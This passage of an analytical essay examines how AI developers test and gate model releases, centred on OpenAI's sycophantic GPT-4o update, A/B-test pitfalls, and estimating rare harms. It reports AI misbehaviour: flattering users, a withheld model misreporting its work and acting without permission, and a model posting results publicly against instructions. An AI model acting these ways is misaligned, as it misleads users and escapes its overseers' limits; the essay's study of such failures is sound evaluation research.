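OpenAI tested the combined model, and those tests should have caught this. Its offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none that it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The company had research projects on related problems, such as mirroring a user's views and emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of the release process. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

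*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version that staff later called HH clearly won the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate of return had by then become an important measure at the company.

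The A/B test could provide less new evidence than it seemed to, because thumbs-up ratings had helped train the model and were also one of the test's metrics. A good result therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked. Side-by-side preferences and return visits are different measurements, but flattery can raise those too. All of these metrics measure whether people liked the model, not whether it was right to agree with them.

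Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their unease against the favourable numbers and released the update.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins the release |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, staff conclude that the model is misbehaving, and late that night they change its standing instructions to limit the damage |
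| Monday, April 28 | A full rollback begins, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

OpenAI expanded the release to everyone in about a day, whereas LinkedIn's engineers advised spending at least a week at a 50% share. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback. A slower ramp would have exposed fewer of them, but it would not have made the metrics look worse, and the alarm came mainly from people complaining in public. Those complaints don't necessarily contradict the A/B test, since a person may like each flattering reply and still be disturbed to notice that the model calls every idea brilliant.

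### A missing metric or a bad decision

One interpretation of the episode is that OpenAI lacked a metric for sycophancy, and that the decision-makers did the best they could with the numbers they had, which all supported the same decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's main conclusion was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy, which it was already developing. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

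The other reading is that OpenAI had the evidence and discounted it. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that the launch was the wrong call and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. If the employees are right, people at the company had named the problem before release but had no measurement of it to weigh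 against the A/B test results.

Testers' unease can produce many false alarms, just as an offline check does when good candidates are rare. If one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and testers object to 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the others, only about 23% of their objections are justified, so decision-makers could usually overrule them without releasing a bad update. OpenAI has not published how often its testers objected to harmless updates.

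However, OpenAI could have postponed the launch rather than cancel it, and used the time to measure what the testers had complained about, for instance by having another model grade a sample of replies for excessive agreement. The company published such a score for its next major model three months later. A delay of a few weeks would have been a small setback compared with a public rollback.

OpenAI's next decision also favours the second reading. The company went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The problem was well known by then, and OpenAI still accepted some sycophancy to keep those gains. A metric would have shown the size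 of that trade, but OpenAI would still have had to decide whether to make it.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised that behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception or personality issues could block a launch despite good A/B results, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a qualitative judgement. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process, and offer some models first to volunteers who would give direct feedback. Release notes would list known limitations, even for small updates. In its first statement, OpenAI had said it would put much more weight on long-term satisfaction.

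OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both offline and live tests of sycophancy. On a fixed set of realistic messages, the average sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of real replies was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. The offline and live results agree well, and this time the A/B test measured the harm directly.

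But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement for now. He worries, however, that training against a score teaches a model to flatter in ways that people don't notice, which would be more dangerous in the long run. This is the third kind of proxy failure, with the new safety metric as the proxy. OpenAI does not say in the card whether it used the same grader for training and for both measurements. If it did, all three figures would miss any subtler flattery that the grader failed to detect.

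Emotional dependence took longer to measure. In August 2025 OpenAI called it hard to measure, partly because it seemed rare. That October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance and described work with more than 170 mental health experts that had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80%. The updated model had been in use since October 3. Having a metric has not eliminated the problem either. The real rate that Williams and colleagues measured more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

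OpenAI kept using the metric on which HH had won. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got done what they came for, but still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Some users found GPT-5 cold compared with its predecessor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

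The strongest evidence that OpenAI will block a launch over a model's behaviour came in September 2026, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks unaided. However, it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

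This is a real change, because in 2025 OpenAI had used deception tests mainly to track progress. But it doesn't settle whether the company would keep the harder part of its promise. GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly on alignment tests that OpenAI already had, whereas HH had good numbers but its testers were uneasy. No publicly known release since then has put OpenAI in that position.

The list of measured outcomes has grown. OpenAI's October 2026 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has sections on mental health, deceptive interactions, and the kinds of case that users had flagged. The mental health tests include some in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies.

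### Better metrics and their limits

Companies usually address this problem by choosing short-term metrics that have predicted long-term outcomes. They look at past experiments that kept a long-running comparison group and check whether the early change in the metric matched the later change in an outcome such as how many customers stayed. Bing's sessions per user is one such metric, based on the assumption that people who come back are satisfied.

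HH shows the weakness of that idea for a chatbot. People return to a search engine mainly because it works, but they can return to a chatbot because it solves their problems or because it agrees with them. The return rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and tracking it for longer may not help. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This isn't proof that heavy use does harm, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but it is a good reason not to count heavy use as success.

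A metric can only be validated against past changes, so one that predicted the long-term effects of fifty changes to a page layout may not predict the effects of a change in a chatbot's personality. AI developers also have few past releases to check a metric against, and slow changes in how people use a chatbot may not appear before the next update.

Another remedy is to ask users. Milli and colleagues summarise a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict how people would answer survey questions about a post and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to stay. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed and a newest-first feed with one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. The redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and users enjoyed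 the platform no less, according to weekly surveys. A platform can therefore improve its content without losing users, although one that depends on advertising may not want to take the risk.

Survey responses are scarcer than clicks, so they are harder to predict and optimise. A more serious problem for chatbots is that a survey can share the bias of the behavioural data it is meant to correct. When asked to compare HH's replies with another version's, people said they preferred HH's. Asking a week later whether the advice turned out well would be more informative than asking at once whether the answer was pleasant, but it would be slower, and many people would not reply.

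Model judges calibrated against human experts can check far more replies than any survey, and a reply can score well with them without flattery. But they assess only what their instructions describe. A developer can at least keep one judge out of training and use it only for release decisions, so that the model is never trained to score well with it.

The remaining option is to rely on expert testers, who may notice something nobody thought to measure. Giving them a veto would have stopped HH, but on the invented figures above it would also stop 30% of harmless updates, and a company under competitive pressure would soon find reasons to override it. A temporary hold is easier to defend. The testers' objection would stop the release for a fixed period, during which they would have to describe the behaviour precisely enough for someone to count it. If the count showed nothing unusual, the company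 would go ahead with the release and add the case to its record of how often its testers were right.

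## Effects that spread beyond the test group or appear later

An A/B test can lead to the wrong conclusion even with well-chosen metrics. The candidate may affect people outside the test group, or its effects may appear only after the test ends. The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that neither problem matters much.

### The isolation assumption

Bottou and colleagues assume isolation when they ask how a system would have performed if, at the time of the log, engineers had replaced one model with another "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". Nobody could do that on a live site, but the question is still precise. Users' intentions and advertisers' ads and bids come from outside the ad engine. The isolation assumption is that, for every page, these are independent draws from one fixed distribution, whichever model is running, so what happens on one page has no effect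 on any other.

An A/B test relies on a similar assumption about users. Suppose a share *q* of users gets the candidate. Let *m*₁(*q*) be their average outcome and *m*₀(*q*) the average outcome of everyone else. Then

effect of full release = *m*₁(1) − *m*₀(0)

result of the test = *m*₁(*q*) − *m*₀(*q*).

If the groups don't affect each other, neither average depends on *q*, and the two quantities are equal. Otherwise the test measures the difference between two groups that share a site, which may differ from the effect of giving everyone the candidate. Both averages can also change as people get used to the candidate, and a two-week test doesn't measure changes that happen after it ends.

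### Competition for the same budget

Suppose an advertiser pays $1 per click and has a budget of $100 a day, which the current version of a site uses up by evening. The company gives half the users a new version that matches ads to people better, making each person 50% more likely to click. Their clicks arrive 1.5 times as fast as the other half's, so they use $60 of the budget by the time it runs out.

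| | Revenue from first half of users | Revenue from second half |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the current version | $50 | $50 |
| Second half gets the candidate | $40 | $60 |
| Everyone has the candidate | $50 | $50 |

The test shows a 50% gain, but the gain disappears at full release because the advertiser still has only $100 to spend. During the test, the candidate's group looked $10 better than it would after release, and the comparison group looked $10 worse than it had before the test.

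*Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) describes how LinkedIn avoids this error. The company randomly divides its members into two groups and splits every advertising campaign in the same proportion. Each part of a campaign has its own budget, can reach only its own group, and paces its spending separately, so the two groups function as separate markets. In the example, each half of the users would have a $50 budget, both budgets would be fully spent, and the test would correctly show no gain.

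Ordinary tests at LinkedIn typically produced a "one to two times overestimation" of the effect compared with budget-split tests. The engineers had not yet seen the error make a gain look like a loss or the reverse. They think this could happen if a change helped campaigns that were short of money and hurt the others.

Budget-split tests were also much better at detecting small effects than tests that randomise whole campaigns, which are far fewer than members, or tests that switch the entire market back and forth between versions. For an effect that a budget-split test had an 80% chance of detecting, the other two methods had a 5% to 12% chance, and false alarms alone would give 5%.

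The method assumes that a campaign with half the budget and half the audience behaves like the full one. This is reasonable when each group has millions of members, but less so in the small first steps of a rollout. Running many such tests at once is also difficult. *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2024) considers running them in parallel in separate parts of the market, but any advertiser who buys in several parts makes those tests interfere with each other.

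Sellers can also compete with each other, and they may have no budget to split. A cheaper listing on Airbnb can take bookings from similar listings. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) describes tests that group listings into clusters, then randomise some clusters as a whole and others listing by listing. A difference between the two estimates indicates how much competition distorts the listing-by-listing test. Randomising users can't isolate the effects of publishers' behaviour either. When publishers changed their posts to suit Facebook's 2018 ranking, they changed them for all users, including any in a control group.

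### Users who learn to ignore ads

People become less willing to look at ads after seeing poor ones and more willing after seeing good ones. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015), a study of Google's search pages, calls these effects ads blindness and sightedness.

With invented numbers, suppose a company shows more ads and revenue rises by 8% at once, but users' willingness to click eventually falls by 10%. If the fall follows an exponential curve with a time constant of 60 days, revenue after *t* days, as a multiple of what it would have been, is

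1.08 × [1 − 0.10 × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/60))].

Revenue is still 5.8% up after two weeks. The gain disappears after about 81 days, and in the long run the company loses 2.8%.

Simply running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem. Seasons and other updates change the immediate effect of the extra ads, often by more than the slow effect that the engineers are looking for. In a summary of the research, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, say they found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model. They changed the experiment in two ways instead:

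- After the test, both groups get the same version for a while. They now see the same kind of ads, so any difference in how they behave must come from what they experienced before. The drawback is that the company learns nothing until the end.
- During the test, a second group gets the candidate for one day only. Google draws this group afresh each day from a large pool of users who otherwise have the current version. On any given day, the one-day group and the long-term group get the same treatment, but only the long-term group has a history with it. This shows learning as it happens.

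After each of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level roughly exponentially, at about the same rate each time. The quality of the ads users had seen, including the quality of the pages they led to, predicted whether willingness to click rose or fell. The effects of changing the design of the page that showed the ads were much harder to predict.

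Google acted on these results in 2011 by changing its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although a short test would have favoured keeping them. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business.

The method identifies users by browser cookies, and people who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual. The researchers doubt that this explains the results, since a skewed sample would not make ad quality such a reliable predictor. But each study took about three months, so even Google had few data points for its predictions.

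*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer test, in which the music service Pandora assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners' sensitivity to ads was three times greater in the long run than in the short run.

Early results can also be too pessimistic, because a new feature may annoy people only until they are used to it. They can be too optimistic if the feature attracts clicks only because it is new. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) studies how treatment effects grow or shrink as users learn.

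### Two recommenders that share training data

Recommenders retrain on what users click, and in most tests both versions learn from the same pool of clicks. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looked for the effects of this shared data in a large recommender. The candidate version promoted recently published content, and the company assigned whole countries to one version or the other. Users in countries that kept the old version also watched or read more recent content if their tastes overlapped with those of users in the treated countries, apparently because clicks from the treated countries had taught the shared system which recent content was good. This evidence is a correlation between countries, not rigorous proof, as the researchers acknowledge.

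Sharing data can even make the worse recommender win the test. Suppose ad A has a click rate of 5% and ad B 8%, but nobody in B's first small audience clicked. A "greedy" recommender always shows the ad with the best record so far, so it keeps showing A and gets 5%. Another recommender picks an ad at random 10% of the time, finds that B is better, and gets 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 6.5%, or about 7.9%. If the two share data, the greedy one also switches to B and gets 8%, so it wins the test. After full release, no other recommender is trying ads at random, and the greedy one can miss the next better ad if that ad starts badly.

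In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove for several common algorithms that a test in which two recommenders share data can favor a greedy recommender that is actually worse. Over *T* rounds, the greedy recommender's real disadvantage grows in proportion to *T*, but the measured difference grows only like log *T* and has the wrong sign. The test still identifies the better recommender when the other is worse because it explores too much.

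They also suggest tracking the average result across all users during an ordinary ramp. If it gets worse as the apparent winner receives more traffic, the test has probably picked the wrong version. A company can instead train each version only on its own group's clicks, but a candidate with 1% of users would then learn from 1% of the data and look worse than it is. Brennan and colleagues mention a partial remedy: comparing two groups of equal size and leaving the remaining users out of the analysis.

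### How these effects could reach language models

Two people chatting with a model don't normally compete for one budget, so the first problem mostly disappears for ordinary conversation, but it returns when models act as agents. Suppose a restaurant releases 100 tables and half the customers have an agent that books 50% faster. Those customers will get 60 of the tables, but giving everyone the agent won't create any more tables. Agents may also negotiate with each other. At a 1% share, the candidate model deals almost entirely with other models, so the test shows little about a market where it mostly deals with copies of itself.

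Shared work causes a similar error. Suppose a candidate model writes code quickly, but the code is hard to maintain. Its users save time, while colleagues with the old version lose time fixing the code. In an A/B test, both effects would make the candidate look better. Randomising whole teams would remove most of this error inside a company, but not for public code and text that anyone may reuse.

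Training data collected during a chatbot test mostly affects the next model, because a chatbot's parameters generally stay fixed during the test. In a recommender test, by contrast, data from one version can train the other. Users' ratings of one chatbot version can help train the next, as they did for the GPT-4o update. Ratings from both test groups may go into the same successor, so comparing the groups can't show what that successor will learn.

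New abilities can also bring new uses that a test may miss. The people in the test came for what the old model could do, and others may arrive only after they hear about the new one. Deployment simulation may miss these uses too, because it starts from the old model's conversations and regenerates only one reply. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) argues that long-term consequences may depend on why people use AI as well as how often, so a change in uses matters.

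### Studies of repeated chatbot use

The most direct evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

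The table gives the difference between the warmer and colder versions, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. The first row compares sessions 1 and 20 of the four-week trial. The other rows compare people who had one conversation with people who had a month of conversations.

| Warmer versions' effect on | One session | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model | +11 | +4 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +1.3 (not significant) | +5.8 |
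| Belief that AI is conscious | +0.9 (not significant) | +4.9 |

A one-session test would have overstated the warmer models' appeal and missed the other two effects. Sadness at the end of conversations also grew over the month, slightly faster with the warmer models. That result is less certain because most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The warmer models had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between warmer and colder models at any point in the month, so a short test would have been enough to compare them on helpfulness.

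The longest study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) split 1,364 Americans into groups with a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. The AI groups discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI became more inclined to ask their AI for advice, relative to friends and family, than people with the neutral one. This shift appeared early and lasted. They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent no less time with others. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, and the difference is small. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only feeling understood by the AI rose over the three weeks.

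An A/B test can miss harm even when it appears within minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems and let some of them use GPT-5, then removed it for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of those three problems, and the others solved 74%. The rule for excluding weak participants probably widened this gap. The second experiment used a fairer rule, and the figures were 71% and 77%. People who had used the AI also skipped more problems, though in the second experiment the difference could be due to chance. A company that measured success only while the assistant was available would have recorded an improvement.

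Evidence over longer periods or at higher levels of use is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users. The study randomised the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but not how much they used the chatbot, and it had no control group without a chatbot. Participants used it for only about five minutes a day on average. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but this could be due to the time of year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and people whose social lives were getting worse for other reasons may have kept using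 the service more.

### Whether short tests are enough for small updates

A developer could reply that these studies compare very different chatbots, or a chatbot with no chatbot, while most updates change much less. Users who already know the product have little to relearn, so any slow effect should be small, and the developer can correct a bad trend in the next update. Some evidence supports this. Helpfulness ratings were stable for a month, and the shift in advice-seeking appeared early. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbots' social behaviour, continued 90 conversations for three more exchanges and found that a bad first reply predicted bad later ones. Bottou and colleagues take a related approach to ads, using data from a system in equilibrium to estimate how a small change would shift that equilibrium.

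Small changes can add up without any single test showing the total, because each test compares a version only with the one before it. Suppose the guardrail margin is 2% and each of five updates in a year raises emotional dependence by 1.5%. Every update could rightly pass, yet dependence would rise by 7.7% over the year. At least one trait has drifted this way. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much they seek relationships, and the average rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

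Facebook keeps some users out of all its tests for long periods to measure the combined effect of many changes, according to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis). An AI developer could do the same, but keeping people on a year-old model would deny them large improvements.

Google's design offers a less demanding way to settle the question. A developer would randomly assign users to the old or new version for three months, then give both groups the same model and compare their reliance on it, their contact with other people, and how well they work without it. It would repeat this for updates of different sizes. If small updates that passed a short test left no difference between the groups, short tests would be good enough for similar updates. If differences kept appearing, the developer would need to find early signals that predict them. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026)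 argue in *Long-term Measurements* for tracking changes in users' behaviour as they happen, which Google's one-day groups would allow.

A developer could more easily find enough people for a study than enough time. Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop in social satisfaction of 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect a tenth as large, a developer would need about 39,000 survey responses in each group, which is feasible for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI's deployment simulation study covered four successive ChatGPT models in about eight months, so a three-month study of one model would often finish after the company had replaced it.

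## Rare, severe and irreversible harm

A company that shows a poor recommender to a few thousand people loses some sales, notices, and switches back. The fifth premise of the argument from precedent is that harm from AI models also appears at small scale and that the company can undo it.

### Why commercial gates accept small losses

Suppose an online shop earns $1 million a day and tests a candidate that lowers revenue by 2%. A three-day test on 5% of customers costs

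$1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 3 = $3,000.

An improvement that raises revenue by 1% brings in $3.65 million over a year, enough to cover about 1,200 mistakes that lose $3,000 each. A shop that refused to risk the $3,000 would probably lose more by missing improvements. For the same reason, LinkedIn's algorithm could allow a fairly high chance of passing a risky change. Each lost sale costs little, lost sales are common enough to measure, and the losses end when the company reverses the change.

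Suppose that one conversation in 100 million with an AI model leads to $1 billion of damage. The average cost is $10 per conversation, almost certainly more than the developer earns from it. But a test of 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of showing no damage at all. Releasing the new model to 1% of users instead of everyone makes an incident 100 times less likely on any given day, but each incident still costs $1 billion.

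### How many conversations a test needs

If a harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is about *e*^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* conversations without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. A test of 10,000 conversations with no incidents therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 3,300. Showing that it is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million conversations with no incidents.

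The test also has to detect the harm. If a grader catches only half the incidents, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and the developer needs 60 million conversations. False alarms are easier to deal with. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000 would flag 300 out of 30 million, all of which people could read.

Showing that a candidate is worse than the current version takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

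6.2 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

conversations. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000, that is about 19,000 in each group. A doubling from 1 to 2 per 100,000 requires 1.9 million, and one from 1 to 2 per 10 million requires 190 million.

A service with a billion conversations a day could collect 190 million in 19 days by giving the candidate model to 1% of users. But at any of these rates, the test relies on about 37 incidents in the candidate's group, compared with 19 in the other group. That many incidents may be acceptable when testing whether a model flatters people more often, but not if each incident is a death.

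Rerunning old conversations offline avoids exposing users to harm, but it still requires as many conversations as a live test would. Williams and colleagues still consider deliberately difficult tests crucial for risks too rare for OpenAI's deployment simulation to detect.

### Sampling from a more dangerous model

Difficult tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in normal use. One solution is to make the failure common on purpose and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with the same reweighting that companies use for ads, except that the researchers build the logging policy themselves. They alter a model's internal activations to create a version that is more prone to harmful replies, and collect *k* of its replies to a given request. Then

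estimate = (1/*k*) Σ *w* *h*.

Here *h* is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the reply's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in 10. If every harmful reply had the same weight, that weight would be 0.001. About 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version would be harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model would be 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the developer had collected 500 replies from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance of finding no harmful replies.

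Reweighting logged replies failed for language models because small differences in probability multiply over a long reply. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by having the unsafe version write only the beginning of a reply and the original model write the rest. The rest has the same probability either way, so it cancels out of the weight. They can also blend the two models' probabilities for each token.

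The method was tested on 313 harmful requests and five fairly small models. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. A test with one reply per request can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

Estimates from 1,000 replies by the unsafe version mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling. The reduction would be much larger in the example above, but real weights vary from reply to reply.

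The comparison can confirm the estimate only for harms common enough to measure in 10,000 ordinary replies. For rarer harms, the estimate may be too low, and nothing would reveal the error. This can happen if the unsafe version hardly ever produces a kind of harmful reply that the original occasionally gives, because the sample will then probably contain no such replies. The method also needs a judge that can recognise harm and access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside tester may not. So far, the researchers have tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

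They also found that the rate of harmful replies to one request is a poor predictor of the rate for similar requests. They had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, none meant to trick the model being tested. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer therefore has to estimate the risk across the many ways people might ask.

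### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of requests to predict how likely the riskiest request in a much larger set is to produce a given harmful output. They measure the probability that each test request produces that output, even if the request has never done so. They then fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to the larger set.

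If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, the trend is

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* *n*^(−*c*),

where *C* and *c* are constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 typically has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. The exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, so each further step multiplies it by three quarters.

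| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces the harmful output |
|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (observed) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 340 |

A model that has never failed in testing could therefore still be on course to fail after release.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

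The average error was much worse, about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average. Most of these tests also used the probability of one fixed sentence as a stand-in for harmful instructions in general, because calculating it takes little compute. Angell and colleagues' method could replace that stand-in with an estimate of the probability of any harmful reply.

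Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, note that the forecast assumes both that the trend will continue far beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of request that turn out to be riskiest. If one request in 100 million gets past a model's safeguards, a test of a million will probably include none, while 10 billion real requests will include about 100. A trend fitted to the other requests may not predict these failures.

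On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models tested. The prompts came from one dataset and the measure is narrow, but underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when deciding whether to release a model. Attackers make the second assumption even harder to satisfy, because they change their requests after a model is released and can share what works.

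Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the trend used to forecast them. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest risk. When they left out a safeguard, the forecast still improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. A developer using this method would therefore have to measure the risk as well as the accuracy of the forecast.

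Other methods search for inputs that trigger a given output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that these methods will probably return zero when such inputs are hard to find. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several methods on very small models, for outputs with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The search methods often returned zero, while one based on the models' internal activations tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimates may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risk. In a release decision, a zero from an unsuccessful search should at least count as missing evidence, because a badly aimed search can return zero even when the model is unsafe.

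Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. In 2026, models under test acted on real outside systems, as Anthropic described in a September assessment, so testing can itself cause harm.

### What a rollback can and cannot undo

A rollback stops the candidate from making more mistakes on the company's own service. If the fault was a rude tone or a slow reply, little else needs repair. But an agent may already have sent an email, deleted a file or made a payment. Backups and refunds can reverse some of these actions if someone arranged for them beforehand, but nothing can undo an email that the recipient has already read.

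OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a mild example of a release that was hard to reverse. During an internal evaluation, a model found a better way to train a small language model and published the result in a public code repository, although OpenAI had told it to post only on the company's Slack. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but people competing to train such models in as few steps as possible had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The information was harmless, but a private document or a stolen password would have been just as hard to take back.

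A developer can't roll back a model after publishing its weights, because anyone may keep and modify a copy. OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* advises considering, before sharing a model's weights, how a malicious person could alter the model. Gradual release helps little, because the first public download is permanent. The developer can give a hosted version to a few users first, but that would not show what others might do with the weights.

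*OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported several lawsuits over self-harm and delusional behaviour among users of that model. Whatever the courts decide about the model's role, rolling it back also could not restore those users' health.

### The cost of taking a model away

Withdrawal can also hurt people who depend on the old model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users as part of an ordinary product change. Some users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return, and paying subscribers could choose it again.

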